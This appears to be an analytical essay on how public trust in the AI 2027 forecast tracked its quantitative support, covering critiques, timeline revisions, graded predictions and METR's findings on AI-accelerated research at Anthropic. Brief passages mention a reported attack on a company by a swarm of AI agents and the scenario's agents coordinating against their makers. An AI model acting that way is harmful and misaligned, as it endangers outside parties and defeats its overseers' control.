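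Another commenter accused Mowshowitz of a double standard, arguing that AI 2027 had also set out to raise the status of a belief, in this case that AI is dangerous and coming soon. The commenter said it had done so through gripping storytelling and a media campaign, which work just as well for false claims as for true ones, and was about 95% sure that Mowshowitz had never seriously criticised it for this. Habryka replied that AI 2027 had done nothing as crude as calling its opponents' work bad in a title, and that it had tried harder than almost any comparable work to be convincing only if its claims were true. He acknowledged that he was biased because he had helped make it.

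The commenter's complaint about tone is fair, since the team had put far more into persuasion than titotal had. But tone has little bearing on whether either side was right. Mowshowitz's more substantial objection was that titotal held an AI forecast to the standards of physics, where models are far more accurate. That is a reasonable defence of uncertain inputs and a short data series, but not of a mislabelled graph, because correct labelling is no harder in forecasting than in physics.

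One reader said that "AI 2027's Graphs Are Made Up And Unjustified" would have been a better title for the critique because it makes a specific claim that people can check. Another objected that the graphs were only a small part of the critique, which also covered the growth curves, the missing variables and the use of such forecasts in general. Both had a point. The word "bad" in the original title covered both the errors in the model and the way the team presented it, so the AI Futures Project could answer it, as it did in December, by saying that errors are normal in a young field. The narrower title would have been harder to answer, at least for the graph in the fold-out box.

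## Did trust in the forecasts follow the strength of their numbers?

If people trusted AI 2027 because of its quantitative backing, their trust should have fallen when critics found faults in the numbers and risen when the team repaired the faults or better data arrived. Whether the forecast date moved earlier or later should not have affected their trust in itself. Readers have better reason to believe a date after the model behind it has been fixed, even if the new date is later and the change sounds like a retreat.

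Careful forecasting doesn't guarantee accuracy, and a badly supported date can still turn out right. People who trust AI 2027 more because events have matched its predictions are being sensible, but they may never have looked at its model.

The table compares six episodes and covers only AI 2027, because Aschenbrenner's essays had no model to correct. The reactions come from headlines, comments and posts, which are better evidence of what people noticed than of how much they believed.

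| When | Support for the numbers | The team's dates | Public reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | Weaker, after titotal's critique | Lifland's moved two years later | Forum readers argued, and some felt misled |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Somewhat better: errors corrected, new model | Later again | News reports of a "delay" |
| Early 2026 | First full check against events: about 65% of the scenario's pace | No immediate change | Mild interest |
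| April 2026 | More data, and one input changed by judgement | About 18 months earlier | Thanks from followers |
| July–September 2026 | Two new methods | Slightly earlier | Alarm in Congress, after AI agents attacked a company |
| November 2026 | Striking new evidence that contradicted the team's own August model | Automated AI research in 2027 | Alarm among people who follow AI |

Public reaction mostly followed the dates in the forecasts and the news. In only a few cases did it closely follow how well the numbers were supported, and the clearest was the reaction of one of the forecasters.

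### The forecasters' own beliefs

In its January 2026 post, the AI Futures Project listed Kokotajlo's and Lifland's past medians for AGI, which it now defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, the month after titotal's critique. He attributed the change to corrections to the timelines model and to "downlift", evidence that AI tools can slow people down. He probably meant METR's randomised trial, in which open-source developers took longer to complete tasks when they could use AI.

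| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The last row applies the team's statement that both medians moved about a year and a half earlier.

Both men had changed their forecasts much more before they had a timelines model. The team infers from probabilities Kokotajlo gave on Metaculus that his median was around 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. By the end of 2022, when he joined OpenAI, it was 2027. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021. He moved it to 2050 after he and other forecasters badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, and by mid-2024 it was 2035. He attributes the last part of that change at least partly to spending time with people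 who expected AGI sooner.

### The "delay"

At the end of December 2025 the team published the AI Futures Model, a new simulation of timelines and takeoff. Its first milestone is the automated coder, a lower bar than the superhuman coder. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the milestone was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032.

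Journalists reported the new dates as a reprieve. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called Kokotajlo a "leading AI doomsayer" who was rethinking when humanity would end. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) said the doom scenario had moved to 2030, although in AI 2027's race ending almost everyone already died in 2030. An Inc article, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), claimed Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027 and now expected superintelligence in 2034.

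The AI Futures Project objected that journalists had made the team sound confident in 2027 and had mixed up modes and medians. It also found that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had attributed the wrong forecast to Kokotajlo. The new model's website opened with a date calculated from Lifland's inputs, which journalists took for Kokotajlo's. Lifland told AXRP that the label was right next to the graphs. The team accepted some of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians prominently, and it changed the website to open with Kokotajlo's inputs.

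Kokotajlo's median AGI date had moved back by about two and a half years since April 2025, and Lifland's by about three and a half. Their most likely years had moved less. Lifland said in the interview, which he seems to have recorded before the April update, that both were still around 2028 or 2029, and that Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Inc's readers, by contrast, saw a delay of seven years.

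Coverage therefore became more critical as the forecast became better supported. The team had corrected known errors and replaced a method it no longer defended, but the press treated the result as a retreat. Readers did have some reason to trust the team less, because nobody should have relied to the nearest year on a median that could move by two to four years in nine months. But that is a reason to doubt the precision of all the team's dates, including the new ones, which headlines presented as news about when the world would end.

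A reader of the team's post suggested that the team adopt a fixed vocabulary for probabilities, as intelligence analysts have, so that a word like "likely" always means the same thing. This might have helped with the first error, but it would have done little to prevent the confusion between modes and medians.

The date was never important to some readers. *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), a blog post published on 22 January, two weeks after the reports of a delay, called the timeline "a small criticism". The blogger suggested adding 20 years to the scenario and asked whether that made anyone feel much better. He or she thought the scenario as a whole unlikely but found its basic elements plausible: companies racing one another, governments letting them, and AI systems behaving in ways nobody predicted. None of these elements depends on the timelines model, so no correction to it could have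 changed this reader's mind much.

### Checking the scenario against events

In early 2026 the team graded its predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the quantitative predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

| Prediction | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
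| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The headline figure of 65% depends on how the team averaged the 15 individual predictions. Weighting them equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concerned computing power, which the team considered less informative than what the models can do. The team therefore based its headline figure on averages by category, which ranged from 58% to 66%.

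METR's time horizons were the most puzzling measure. AI was moving at 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with a run of the real timelines model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace when compared with the curve the team had drawn for its public graph. The mislabelled graph had made the forecast look better in mid-2025, but now made it look worse.

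AI's contribution to research also scored badly, mainly because the team had started from too high an estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, which it later lowered.

In the scenario, progress from full coding automation to superintelligence takes up 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team moved those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. By July 2026 it thought 75% was closer to the truth. Without the allowance for slower growth, that pace puts the start around August 2027 and the end around December 2028.

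Readers took the grades calmly. One commenter was surprised that the figure was as low as 65%, because progress had felt only a little slower than forecast. Another gave one prediction a B or B−, complaining that the scenario had models being updated "frequently" without saying how often. Months earlier, a forum reader had made a simpler estimate. Benchmark scores forecast for August 2025 had nearly been reached in late September, five months after publication instead of four. If that 25% delay persisted, the events forecast for January 2027 would happen around June.

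The grades are evidence of accuracy mostly for the easier part of the forecast, which largely extended existing trends. Anyone extending the same trends would have earned similar marks. The disputed steps, in which AI speeds up its own development and growth turns superexponential, had not yet been reached.

### Earlier dates, and an update few people noticed

In April 2026 the forecast dates began to move earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The team had good reasons for the change. METR had revised its measurements and tested new models, and the team had shortened its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5.

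Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months per doubling. Assuming exponential growth, his impression of one model therefore accounts for roughly a third of the change in his date.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made the change that should have raised trust the most by writing that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". They said it was unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, and that people disagreed strongly about whether growth would be superexponential. Critics had been making both points for more than a year.

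The August update therefore added two other ways of estimating the date, neither of which relies on METR's horizons. One uses the revenue of AI companies. The other, which the forecasters preferred, starts from how much AI speeds up the companies' software engineers. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5, and the model projects that this gain will keep doubling until it reaches the level expected of an automated coder. The dates hardly changed, and the team said it felt somewhat more confident in them.

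The August update, which improved the method and left the dates alone, was also the least popular of the year's three, with 118 likes compared with 165 for April's and 318 for November's. Likes measure excitement better than trust, though, and the blog's audience may have grown.

### The summer's incidents and the November report

Interest in AI 2027 grew outside the team's readership after the July attack on Hugging Face and September's calls for a slowdown, but neither strengthened the evidence for its dates.

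In AI 2027, AI agents coordinate with one another and act against their makers' wishes. The incidents made that part of the forecast easier to believe, because a swarm of agents attacked an outside company. The incidents were a good reason to take AI 2027 more seriously in September 2026 than in June, but not a reason to expect superintelligence in 2027 rather than 2030.

On 5 November, METR published evidence about the date from an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no sign of bottlenecks large enough to stop it. In informal polls and interviews, staff using the best internal model estimated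 that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, said that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 after all. They used METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration to estimate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which they put five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. If nobody deliberately slowed down, they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

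They reached 2027 by several routes:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line gave July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gave late 2027.
- Extending engineers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028.
- Running the August model again, and keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027.

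Much of the data behind these methods comes from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The methods could all be wrong if Anthropic is unusual or its staff overestimate their own productivity.

The post also reported that even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had in August given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. The forecasters looked for the cause but could not reach a strong conclusion. The model could be wrong, METR's estimate could be too high, or both. METR itself would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. The forecasters mostly concluded that the model was wrong.

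The August 2026 model had better methods than the one published with AI 2027, but it gave almost no probability to what METR reported three months later. The original story, whose date came largely from Kokotajlo's judgement in early 2024, now looks closer to events. This does not vindicate the 2025 timelines model, which, once corrected, gave a superhuman coder only about a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. The new evidence also comes from measurements inside Anthropic that nobody outside the company had in April 2025.

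It also doesn't show whether the story was right, because the new 2027 date is another forecast and the scenario's main events are still in the future.

The November evidence is more direct than anything in the research supplements, and much harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions make it "harder for others to check METR's work". He said that publishing the details would help competitors go faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds its own successors), Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic had removed the analysis of bottlenecks. Critics and defenders of AI 2027's takeoff forecast had argued about bottlenecks in 2025. Outsiders cannot check the redacted parts of METR's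 report the way they could run the 2025 model and find its bugs.

Many people changed their minds anyway, and Mowshowitz found that odd. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had already included an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he asked whether people had needed "three people from METR" before they would believe what the companies were telling them. Waiting for METR was reasonable, because Anthropic, unlike METR, was preparing to sell shares. But it means that people were responding to who reported the number as well as to the number itself.

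Mowshowitz agreed that progress was well ahead of the original AI 2027 timeline, but he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He advised against any plan that works only if the crucial events happen in 2027, or only if they don't. Expectations of rapid progress also spread beyond specialists. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), published on 19 November by the military news site Defense One, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

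### What readers said they trusted

In the LessWrong discussion of titotal's critique of AI 2027, one commenter said they had never put much stock in the technical part. The commenter had given weight only to the forecasters' intuitions, because the forecasters were smart and had a good record of predicting AI. Learning that they had chosen many inputs by judgement therefore did little to reduce the commenter's trust.

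The same commenter said readers who had taken the forecast for a plain extension of measured trends would have good reason to be disappointed. The commenter thought the marketing had been "kind of misleading" but felt torn, because AI 2027 had been "good propaganda if nothing else". Someone else replied that people with real reasons for a belief shouldn't have to exaggerate to spread it.

Trusting the forecasters instead of the model is defensible, but it does not avoid the model's errors. The timelines model had helped to set Lifland's median, so anyone who adopted that median in April 2025 was relying on a number partly affected by the model's bugs.

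Another commenter guessed that AI 2027 mostly widened the range of futures people could imagine, and that few readers became confident in the 2027 date. Lifland had a similar impression. He told AXRP that many people had moved in the right direction, towards thinking that AGI could come quickly, though some were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the team's median.

Titotal described a stronger effect, since he had met people who were basing life decisions on the forecast. These accounts are compatible, because the same story could make most readers slightly more open to short timelines and a few much too sure. But the people who described their reactions chose to do so, and most belong to online communities that were already arguing about AI. Their testimony is good evidence that some readers trusted AI 2027 without relying on the model, though it can't show how common that was among the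 roughly one million visitors to the website or among viewers of the videos.

### Other reasons to trust the forecasts

Readers could have trusted AI 2027 for several reasons besides its numbers. Its opening says the scenario drew on trend extrapolations, but also on war games, expert feedback, "experience at OpenAI, and previous forecasting successes".

Journalists often led with the OpenAI connection. The Austrian magazine Industriemagazin presented AI 2027 as a warning from a former OpenAI researcher. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü, in *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* ("He risked everything to warn"), reported that Kokotajlo had risked about $2 million of shares by refusing to sign an agreement that would have stopped him criticising OpenAI. OpenAI later let him keep the shares. His refusal is strong evidence that he is sincere but much weaker evidence that his dates are right, since a sincere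 person can be wrong by a decade and his inside knowledge was a year old when AI 2027 came out.

Kokotajlo's earlier predictions are a better reason for trust, because they at least concern forecasting. An editor's column in the Russian business daily Kommersant, *На земле только и говорят, что об ИИ* ("All anyone on Earth talks about is AI"), introduced him as the man who had predicted a year before ChatGPT that AI would make realistic photos and videos and diagnose illnesses better than doctors. It reported his 2027 forecast without any of the supporting research. Reputation can also explain why the January "delay" did little lasting damage, since readers who trust a forecaster's record can accept a new date from him as easily as the old one.

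Lifland gave the storytelling much of the credit. He told AXRP that a scenario feels more pressing and real than an abstract argument, and that people are more likely to finish it. He thought Scott Alexander's rewriting probably accounted for a very large part of the project's success, although Alexander spent much less time on it than the other four. Lifland still expected the team's next scenario, which became *AI 2040*, to have far more supporting research than AI 2027, with a main text of about the same length.

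Timing probably mattered as well. By April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, and AI 2027 cited these predictions near the top of its website. One forum commenter thought AI 2027 reflected what well-informed people online already expected, and that far fewer people had been following AI when Kokotajlo published his 2021 scenario. That scenario is the closest comparison, since it had the same lead author and a similar year-by-year format but none of the supplements. It reached a much smaller audience. But Kokotajlo was also less well known then, ChatGPT did not exist and Alexander had not rewritten the text, so the comparison cannot show how much the supplements added.

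An experiment could separate these explanations by giving some readers the story alone, others the story with its supplements, and a third group the supplements with the errors explained. If the first two groups believed the forecast equally, the supplements would not have made it more convincing. If the third group believed it as much as the second, readers' trust would not have depended on the model being right.

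Aschenbrenner invests money on his own forecasts, so his readers can also look at his fund's results. The fund opened alongside the essays, so its results cannot explain why people took *Situational Awareness* seriously in June 2024, though they could explain why some people still do. Profits from AI investments would support what he wrote about chips, electricity and spending, as do the favourable grades in reviews such as *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), which found three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong and four still undecided. But an investor can profit from building data centres whether or not another five orders of magnitude produce an automated researcher, and Aschenbrenner had no measurement for that step.
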